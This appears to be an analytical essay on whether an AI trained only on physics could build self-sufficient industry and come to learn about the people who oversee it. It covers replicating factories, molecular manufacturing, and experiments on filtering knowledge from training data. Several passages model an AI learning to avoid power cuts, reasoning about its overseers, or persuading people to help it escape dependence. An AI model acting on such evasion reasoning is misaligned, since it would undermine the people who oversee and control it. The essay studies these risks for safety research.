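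The lunar design reduces this problem by using aluminium wire, since the soil is nearly 7 per cent aluminium. The factory needs only 18 elements and can reach full closure by processing 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of output. A factory that needed the 84 elements American industry used in the 1970s would have to process 2,984 kilograms. Either factory could pass 90 per cent closure with no more than 14 kilograms.

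Computer chips are an obstacle to closure for a different reason. Silicon is abundant almost everywhere, but turning it into an advanced chip takes extreme purity and precision, and a long chain of specialised companies. Some refine the silicon and slice it into wafers, while others make the light-sensitive chemicals, the gases and the mirrors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest patterns, using parts from thousands of suppliers. A single one of its most advanced machines weighs more than NASA's whole lunar seed. A few manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use ASML's machines to make the chips, and three companies make most of the memory that goes with them.

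Much of the know-how is also secret or exists only in the habits of experienced engineers. A system that knew all the published physics would still have to rediscover how a particular factory gets most of its chips to work, or learn it from the people who know.

A system could use older kinds of chips, which are much easier to make. The pi system would calculate more slowly on them and need more power and machinery for every digit, but this might be worthwhile if it could make such chips in bulk.

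### Building up to full closure

In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA proposed sending the Moon a much smaller set of machines that could not reproduce. The first shipments would be about 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots. These would use poor lunar alloys to make a second generation of machines, heavier and cruder than the first. Each later generation would improve on the one before, and Earth would keep sending whatever the machines could not yet make.

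Electronics are the last components to reach full closure. In the model, the third generation of machines is the first to use mostly local electronics, and the targets for the third to sixth generations are 90, 95, 99 and 100 per cent. The fourth generation includes building chip-printing machines that themselves contain chips from Earth. When Metzger and colleagues left out chip-making altogether, the mass needed from Earth grew exponentially, as it does in the closure table, and they concluded that full closure was necessary.

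The process takes about twenty years. In the slower of the two main cases, people land 12 tonnes on the Moon in total and end up with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, they land 41 tonnes and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. These results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. Both cases assume about half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers at the time managed only 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speeds, a single generation could take ten years to build the next.

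The plan achieves independence only at the end. Until then, people on Earth control many of the robots remotely, and Metzger and colleagues warn that this workforce would be expensive and would keep growing. People also supply the designs, which is the main reason lunar industry can repeat three centuries of industrial history so quickly. The lunar machines need no knowledge of society, because NASA or a company would handle budgets, suppliers and launch licences.

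### How fast automated industry could double

Recent work starts from the existing economy, where closure is less of a problem because every industry is present. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and can therefore control robots. He asks how fast industry could grow if it no longer needed human workers. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

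The method for finding the fastest possible growth also comes from von Neumann. Suppose a robot can either make 4 tonnes of steel a year or assemble 2 new robots a year, and each robot contains 2 tonnes of steel. An economy with 100 robots grows fastest with 50 on each job. In a year they make 200 tonnes of steel and use all of it to assemble 100 new robots, so the number of robots doubles. If making steel takes twice as much robot time, the best plan puts about 67 robots on steel and 33 on assembly, and growth falls by only a third, from 100 per cent a year to 67.

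Binder finds that American industry, using its 2017 methods, could double its output roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to somewhat under two years. Giving up fossil fuels, at today's production costs, makes it close to two years. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, output would double every 20 months.

Better technology could shorten these times, but only to a limit. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder bases this limit on the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than about 10 per cent a day, so it needs at least a week to double. The minimal solar power system that Binder designs could double on a timescale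 of weeks.

These calculations show how fast an automated economy could copy itself once it existed. Binder says the necessary factories and machines do not exist yet, and he expects the present economy to take several years to build them. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, prices would rise, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, similarly begins with AI directing human workers and later moves to robots that build robots. In both accounts, creating the automated economy starts with a great deal of buying, hiring and persuading.

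Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They found that the first components to run out would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and that this would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

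Binder's yearly doubling is also little evidence of whether anyone would allow it. He thinks regulation would slow the process but not stop it, since a country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), liked his essay but thought his analyses showed only that an industrial explosion was possible, not likely. The supply of chips is a good reason for caution. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of chips and robots would hardly affect the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. But he assumes the economy can get as many as it will pay for, and a few companies that refused to sell could slow growth more than a tenfold price increase would.

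### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

A much smaller seed would avoid many of these difficulties. Molecular manufacturing, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), would build things by putting molecules exactly where a design called for them. Such a machine might copy itself from common substances, without mines, smelters or chip factories. If a one-gram seed doubled every day, it would pass 100 tonnes on the 27th day.

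Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligent AI could use such machines to replace everything it depends on people for. In the best-known version of his story, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a crude first machine, which builds better ones.

He has two good arguments that this is possible. The first is that bacteria already copy themselves from simple materials, using proteins held in shape by weak forces. Machines with strong chemical bonds throughout might outperform them as aeroplanes outperform birds. The second is that sceptics have a poor record of judging what intelligence can do without experiments. In 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, which is far from a superintelligence, later did so by finding patterns in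 proteins that scientists had already studied. An AI designing its own machines would have an easier task in one respect, since it could choose only proteins whose folding was easy to predict.

Critics reply that building such machines would take years of laboratory work. An engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have tested every component on it. Molecular machinery has no comparable catalogue of tested components. An AI would need skilled laboratories, which universities and companies own, to run experiments, build prototypes and report exactly how they failed. It could not easily disguise the work as other research, because experiments on other subjects would not produce the right data.

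Simulation can replace some of these experiments, but computing time rises steeply with the size of the system. With one very accurate method for calculating how molecules behave, it grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of atoms, so a system ten times as large takes about ten million times as long. With a faster method, it grows with the third power, so the same system takes about a thousand times as long, but this method uses approximations that someone has to check. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that only the basic building blocks need detailed simulation, much as chip designers simulate a single transistor closely and then treat it as a simple switch. This is a fair reply if existing data are enough to get the first building blocks right, but nobody knows whether they are.

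Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that hardly anyone has tried to work out how hard nanotechnology would be to develop, even with abundant AI. They suggest asking how much sooner it would arrive with many AIs that matched human abilities, and then how much sooner if those AIs worked a hundred times faster. The answer depends on how much of the development time is spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project needs seven years of thinking and three years of experiments that can't overlap with it. AIs that think a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in less than a month, but the project would still take just over three years.

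How much the AI must know about people during those three years depends on whether its operators arrange the laboratory work. If they do, as the behaviorist genie's user would, the AI can concentrate on chemistry. If it has to arrange the work against their wishes, it needs to know how laboratories take orders and probably how to reassure the people who work in them. Even in Yudkowsky's quick version, a story about escaping dependence on people, the AI understands people quite well and must pay or persuade one of them.

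One of Yudkowsky's readers questioned his idea that an AI could achieve something decisive by thinking only about matter, suggesting that the technologies required might be impossible to design without thinking about minds. For example, a machine that spreads through a city to collect metal has to survive whatever the residents do to it, which could include burning it, poisoning it or cutting off its materials. Its designer can't predict these dangers from chemistry alone. Yudkowsky replied that physics and biology already give good reason to believe that molecular machines are possible. That addresses doubts about whether the machines can exist, but people might still be able to stop them easily.

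A better reply for his side is that speed could make up for ignorance. People need time to notice a problem and agree on what to do, and a seed that doubles every day would leave them very little time. But everything would have to work on the first attempt, which brings back the problem of doing without experiments.

### Where the first machines come from

Full closure would free a system from its suppliers only after it had its first machines. Even with a perfect design for a 100-tonne seed, the pi system would have no furnace, laser or robot arm, and it couldn't make them without a working seed. It would have to buy them, steal them or get someone to provide them.

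The cost of launching a lunar seed is fairly clear. Metzger and colleagues put launch costs at about $10,000 a kilogram to low Earth orbit, and assume that landing each kilogram on the Moon requires launching four kilograms to orbit. At those rates, a 100-tonne seed would cost $4 billion to launch, and their own 12-tonne seed about $0.5 billion. Launch costs have since fallen. But neither figure includes developing the machines, which might cost far more than launching them.

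A seed on Earth needs no rocket, but its buyer has to find machine tools, chemicals, chips and a building to house them. An ordinary company could do this over several years. The pi system would have difficulty with the rule-level and mind-level parts, such as getting credit or explaining to a toolmaker why it wanted one of each machine.

A system with full closure would need this help only once, so one enthusiastic investor or careless operator might be enough. Without closure, the system depends on its suppliers every year, which gives them many chances to change their minds. Domain restriction could therefore keep a system from assembling its own seed, but it would do much less to limit a system whose owners had already built one. Binder expects capital to flood into automated factories, so owners might rush to build seeds.

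### Land and sunlight, on Earth and in space

A self-sufficient factory also needs land. The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a machine that lives in the desert, makes copies of itself from ordinary rock and turns sunlight into electricity. In Freitas and Gilbreath's retelling, the descendants of a single machine could soon produce ten times the total power output of the United States. The machine buys nothing, but Congress debates bitterly whether to let it spread across the western states, and it gets its licence only on condition that each machine records the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned. Its manufacturer later sells a version to developing countries, with a guarantee that holds only if the buyer keeps people out of the area while it grows.

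Dyson's machine had complete closure, but he still expected it to need permission. Such a machine would need permission because it would occupy so much land. NASA's seed covers a little over one hectare. If a factory on Earth took up the same area per tonne, ten doublings would bring it to nearly 12 square kilometres, about nine times the site that Microsoft bought from Mount Pleasant in 2023. After twenty doublings it would cover about as much land as Qatar. It would generate its own electricity and need no grid connection, but its solar panels would take up land that people were using or wanted to leave alone. Ore on Earth is also richer than lunar soil, and copper ore often contains hundreds of times more copper. This makes closure easier, but the factory would have to deal with a mine owner.

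Metzger and colleagues list "free real estate" among the reasons that lunar industry could grow exponentially. The Moon has no residents to object, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 no country can claim it as territory. But exponential growth would eventually use up the free space. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that about 3 billion seeds would cover the whole lunar surface, and reaching that number from a single seed takes fewer than 32 doublings. Earth's land area is about four times as large, so covering it would take only two more doublings.

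Governments could still object to a lunar industry that has no neighbours. The same treaty requires them to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a private seed would need approval before launch. Metzger and colleagues also see a serious risk to national security, since the first country to control such an industry could keep a permanent lead in industrial power over all others. Its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it early. In the slower version of the plan, the lunar industry stays at around 100 tonnes and depends on electronics from Earth until it reaches full closure. During those years, a government could halt its growth by blocking the next shipment of chips.

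## Experiments on removing knowledge of people and on relearning it

A government can stop a lunar factory by withholding its chips, and a fraud reviewer can stop the pi system by closing an account. A system that keeps losing resources this way might start to learn about whoever is responsible, as Shah feared a STEM AI would. Whether it does depends on how useful that knowledge would be and what information is available to learn from.

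### When learning pays

Suppose the pi system has a plan to expand that is worth G if it succeeds and L if somebody blocks it, and the chance of a block is q. On average, the plan is worth (1 − q)G + qL. If the system first spends c on learning, and this cuts the chance of a block to r, the average becomes (1 − r)G + rL − c. Learning is therefore worthwhile whenever (q − r)(G − L) is greater than c.

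With G = 100, L = 10, q = 0.6, r = 0.1 and c = 20, the plan is worth 46 without learning and 71 with it. The system would gain from learning at any cost below 45.

Small purchases justify much less learning. If a server is worth 1 to the system and a refused order is worth 0.1, the same knowledge adds only 0.45 to the value of each order. The system would have to place 45 orders for the learning to be worthwhile.

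The formula assumes that the system already treats the blockage as something it can learn about, because it has to estimate r before it has learned anything. If it treats blocked plans like memory corruption from cosmic rays, it will expect them to be just as common after learning. Its estimate of r will then equal q, so it will see no benefit in learning, however little effort that takes, and will never collect the data that would correct its estimate.

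A system might learn from its own records how to avoid power cuts, even if it knows nothing about the people responsible for them. Suppose it has tried to expand forty times. In twenty attempts it started all the new machines at once, and people cut the power nineteen times. In the other twenty it started them gradually, and people cut the power five times. The system observes only that the power went off, but chance would almost never produce such a large difference. It now has reason to think that its own actions affect the outcome, and it can start its machines gradually from then on.

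An agent that learns by trial and error needs even less. It repeats whatever has earned a reward, so it could learn to start gradually without calculating the value of anything.

### What the surroundings give away

A system can also learn about people from the things they have made. In a data centre, for example, the racks stand far enough apart for somebody to walk between them, the lights go off at seven, and the strongest locks are on the doors to the most expensive equipment. Tasks also carry information about people, and *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that puzzles contain more of it if their designers have tuned them towards human problems. A thousand scheduling puzzles in which no worker ever has a shift longer than twelve hours contain a fact about workers, even if the workers are labelled "units".

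Board games are an unusually clean example. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models only on sequences of moves. The Othello games consisted of random legal moves, so the models could learn the rules but nothing about how people like to play. The chess games were played by people online.

Some of the chess models were trained without any games in which a player put the other's king in check. When these models were tested on replies to check, the legal move they ranked highest matched the human player's choice in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on games with checks. The models could therefore predict what people would do in a situation absent from their training data. Some of this is knowledge of chess more than of people, since players tend to choose good moves,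 and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that deliberately uses this kind of evidence. A robot enters a simulated room where a person called Alice has been acting for some time, but it never sees her. It considers different things she might want, works out which pasts could have led to the present state of the room, and favours the preferences that make that state most likely.

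In one room, a toy train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery. The room began with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. Under its instructions, the robot earns reward only for standing at a purple door.

Here is an example of the inference with invented numbers. Suppose the robot initially thinks Alice is as likely to care about the train as not. If she cares, the chance of finding one battery gone and the train running might be 80 per cent. If she doesn't, that chance might be 5 per cent, because she would have had to move the battery for no reason. The probability that she cares is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 94 per cent.

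In the experiment, the robot delivered the remaining battery to the train and otherwise stayed at the door. Two other methods, which penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, failed because they treated using a battery as damage. But the robot also concluded that Alice didn't want batteries. Wanting a running train and wanting fewer batteries leave almost the same evidence, so the algorithm could hardly tell them apart.

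Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their robot a lot of help. They supplied a model of how the room worked, the features to look at, and the assumption that somebody with preferences had been there. The pi system would have to infer that last part on its own.

Another of their rooms shows that the present state of the world does not always reveal what people value. A vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, and the robot walked straight through it. The vase had been intact, but that was no evidence that Alice valued it, because she had never had a reason to go near it. The farmland in Caledonia posed a similar problem. A field beside a power station may be empty because the residents treasure it or because nobody has yet tried to build there, and it would look the same either way.

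Watching people act doesn't always reveal what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that people have false beliefs and biases, so a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. For example, a customer who rents a slow server may want to save money or may not know that faster ones exist.

The experiments in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) suggest that agents trained by reward pick up some information about the preferences of people in their environment, even when no one has built an algorithm for learning them.

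Researchers have also reported that one AI model can pick up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. Models are unlikely to learn about people this way. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, the effect did not appear when the two models had different base models, and people share no base model with an AI. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning.

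### Keeping knowledge out

Developers could filter a system's training data to try to keep it ignorant of people. The best evidence on how well filtering works comes from experiments with technical topics.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version of a test of this knowledge. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning.

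O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, using about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models that had learned the facts and then had them suppressed. The researchers admit that a determined attacker could easily afford more computing than they used, but they think good text may be harder to get, since their documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

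The filter gave little protection once the model was given the facts. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions about biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract first. When the researchers combined retraining with supplied text, every defence they tested failed.

A pi system that had never learned contract law might use a provider's terms of service in the same way. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* had read a huge amount of other English and plenty of other biology, so an abstract only had to supply one missing fact. A system that did not know what a promise is would get much less from the terms of service.

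Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge out of training data and found that removing individual words and phrases worked better than removing whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made the model slightly worse at biology but didn't harm its performance in other subjects.

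The filtered models could still recognise medicine. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could tell medical text from other text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. It had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They suggest that the models were separating what they had seen in training from what they hadn't. This matters for the assumption behind the value of learning, because a system ignorant of people might still detect that something in its surroundings is unlike anything it knows, which would be a reason to investigate.

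Medical knowledge also came back with little retraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures recovery by how well a model predicts articles from the medical archive PubMed. A filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after roughly 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a short novel. As a second defence, Glarou and Jaggi trained a model on the filtered text while regularly adjusting it to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. This model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, roughly twenty times as many but still only about a ten-thousandth of its original training text.

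A model could recover from filtering after 100,000 tokens in one experiment and resist 300 million in another, probably because the experiments used different definitions of recovery. A model can learn to write like a medical journal long before it learns which mutation made a particular virus more infectious. Similarly, a system trying to rent servers might learn to write a polite email to the provider long before it learns what the provider will refuse.

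Marosi and Antal measured how the amount of training needed to relearn a subject changes as a model improves. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text from which they had removed nearly all documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model at the same general level. When they stopped filtering, the model closed half the gap with 2.1 per cent of the training text that the unfiltered model had needed to get that far.

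In another experiment, the researchers withheld the capitals of countries and began supplying them at six different points in training. Models that got the capitals at any of the three earliest points never reached the target accuracy, while those that got them later did. Models that got them at the last point needed less than 2 per cent of the data that a new model needed. Filtering therefore delays a skill, and the better a model becomes at everything else, the less data it needs to learn what was missing.

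How much less data a trained model needs to learn a new skill depends on whether the skill fits what the model already knows. Marosi and Antal invented a chess rule that was just as hard to learn from scratch as the real rule for escaping check, but made no sense as chess. Trained models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the invented rule as the real one. A model that has made progress in physics might therefore need much less data to learn chemistry, but not much less to learn how landlords think.

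### Facts that nobody stated

A filter can remove only what it detects, and some facts can be inferred from documents that never mention them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could make such inferences. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between well-known cities and "City 50337", an invented name for Paris. The well-known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, so no single statement was enough to identify it. After training, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and use this to answer questions about what people eat there.

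Models in the same study worked out a coin's bias from individual tosses, and what a mathematical function did from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But the ability was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions.

Later experiments found that models also draw conclusions about people. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the model began to behave as if it were Hitler. They also trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century, describing the telegraph as a recent invention. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained a model on 200 dry economics questions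 with slanted answers, and its opinions on very different subjects shifted in the same political direction. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later.

In all these cases, the models had already read about Paris, Hitler and the nineteenth century, so the new data only had to point to one of them. A model that had never heard of Paris could at best have worked out the city's coordinates. Similarly, a system that knew only physics might infer from thousands of delivery records that something slows every shipment in late December, but it couldn't conclude that the cause was Christmas.

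It is harder to tell why models still get some removed facts right. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared small models trained with and without the documents that supported particular facts. Removing these documents had much less effect than removing the evidence for a point of grammar. With Wikipedia as the training text, the full model got only 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong. The filtered model may have inferred the rest from other documents, or guessed some of them, since the test was multiple choice.

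### When the subject is people

Medicine, Rust and capital cities are much narrower subjects than people. Documents about Rust made up 0.22 per cent of Marosi and Antal's training text, and those about astronomy 0.53 per cent. Glarou and Jaggi removed a larger share, the fifth of their text that scored highest for medical content. A filter for knowledge of people would have to remove far more, because such knowledge appears even in technical writing. A water pump manual, for example, is written for a reader with two hands, warns against shortcuts that impatient people take, and ends with a warranty. Discarding the whole manual would leave the system knowing less about pumps, while removing only the sentences about people may leave in the instruction to lock the valve before leaving the room, which implies that someone else might open it.

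A model can also learn part of a removed skill from the data that remains. Marosi and Antal estimated how much their chess models learned about escaping check from the rest of the games. The estimate fell by 63 per cent when they also removed the training signal from related positions, in which a careless move would expose the king. Removing unrelated positions reduced it by between 19 and 33 per cent. Developers can find and remove the data related to a small skill, but nearly everything that people write is related to knowledge about people. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from only the stray French phrases in English documents.

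O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Much rule-level knowledge is precise. The American law against onion futures, for example, appears in relatively few documents, so a filter could probably find most of them. But the idea that a seller might be bluffing appears in many kinds of text, including novels, sports reports and arguments about parking. Filtering is therefore likely to be better at removing contract law than at removing the general understanding of people that a negotiator uses. Facts about particular people are precise too, though, so developers could probably keep a system from learning which member of a village board dislikes noise.

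### Models that have hardly met people

Developers could avoid the problem by never training on ordinary human text. A few models were trained in nearly this way, but the researchers were studying other questions and didn't test what the models knew about people.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models that read protein sequences instead of text. These models can help predict the results of laboratory tests on proteins, but they cannot represent prices or promises. The researchers withheld viral proteins from one model's training data. Training the model on a mixture of test results, some from viruses, closed part of the resulting performance gap. Training it on the withheld sequences before the test results closed the gap completely.

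Marosi and Antal trained similar models on written formulas for molecules. One model, which had never been trained on the digits that close a ring of atoms, gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004 where a ring should have closed. After two training steps with the missing digits restored, the probability was 0.36, so a model that seems to know nothing about something can still learn it very easily.

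Even this data reflects human choices. The formulas came from ZINC22, a catalogue built largely around compounds that chemical suppliers offer to make, so a model trained on it learns something about which molecules suppliers think they can sell. Protein databases similarly contain more proteins from the organisms that interest biologists.

Fully artificial data avoids most of this. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained models on grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. These models then learned human language faster and better than models without this first stage, and even better than models whose first stage used ordinary web text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the benefit persists in larger models, though apparently for reasons other than grammar.

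These results weaken the argument that a system trained on physics would find people as hard to learn about as nonsensical chess. Training on abstract patterns seems to make a model better at learning from human text later. But the researchers who used the grids still expect models to need human language to learn what words mean. A system trained only on grids would start with some general skill at finding patterns but no knowledge of things like invoices.

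*Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model with the opposite gap. It was trained on text from before 1931, so it has read about merchants, contracts and confidence tricksters but should know nothing about computers. After seeing some examples of Python code, it could write simple functions. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus. Its developers say that later text slipping into the training data is a persistent problem, so the model may know somewhat more than intended. A few examples were enough for a simple task in an unfamiliar subject, but a model trained on a large amount of human reasoning may be much better at using examples than one trained only on protein sequences.

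### Learning when, and learning why

After its forty attempts to expand, the pi system knows that people usually cut the power when it starts many machines at once. This is signal-level knowledge. The system doesn't have mind-level knowledge, which would include knowing that a technician has an alarm for sudden jumps in power use and thinks the machines are faulty when it rings, and that his manager would shut everything down if she saw the electricity bill.

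The value-of-learning formula suggests which the system would have reason to learn first, the pattern of blocks or why they happen. Suppose that finding the pattern costs 5 and cuts the chance of a block from 0.6 to 0.25, as in the system's own records. Suppose also that finding out why blocks happen costs another 15 and cuts the chance to 0.1. The table gives the average value of plans of three sizes, minus the cost of learning.

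| Value if it succeeds | Value if blocked | Learn nothing | Learn which actions get blocked | Also learn why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.75 | −10.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 46 | 72.5 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 460 | 770 | 890 |

For the smallest plan, the system does best by learning neither the pattern nor the reason behind it. For the middle plan, learning the pattern is enough, and only the largest plan makes it worth learning the reason. The figures are invented, but patterns will usually be easier to learn than reasons. The system can find a pattern in records it already has, but it can't observe the reason directly, and several reasons may fit the same records.

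Experiments with language models also suggest that a model can predict people fairly well before it understands minds. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements in a simple task about what somebody wanted or believed. But it failed a logically equivalent task, and its predictions of what people would do were often inconsistent with the beliefs and desires it attributed to them, even though it had been trained on an enormous amount of text about people. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may do better.

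*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that using reinforcement learning to reward small language models for correct answers failed to give them an understanding of minds that carried over to new problems. A system rewarded for gaining machines might not learn to understand people either, because any rule that got it more machines would earn the reward, even if the rule had nothing to do with what people thought.

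Understanding the manager's reasons becomes useful when the pattern stops working. Once she sees the bill, she will cut the power no matter how slowly the machines started. A system that understood her concern about money could have offered to run at night, when electricity is cheaper.

In the table, learning why looks most attractive for the largest plans, but those plans also have the fewest precedents to learn from. A system trying to obtain its first gigawatt would have to learn most of what it knows about people from text or from somebody who already understood them.
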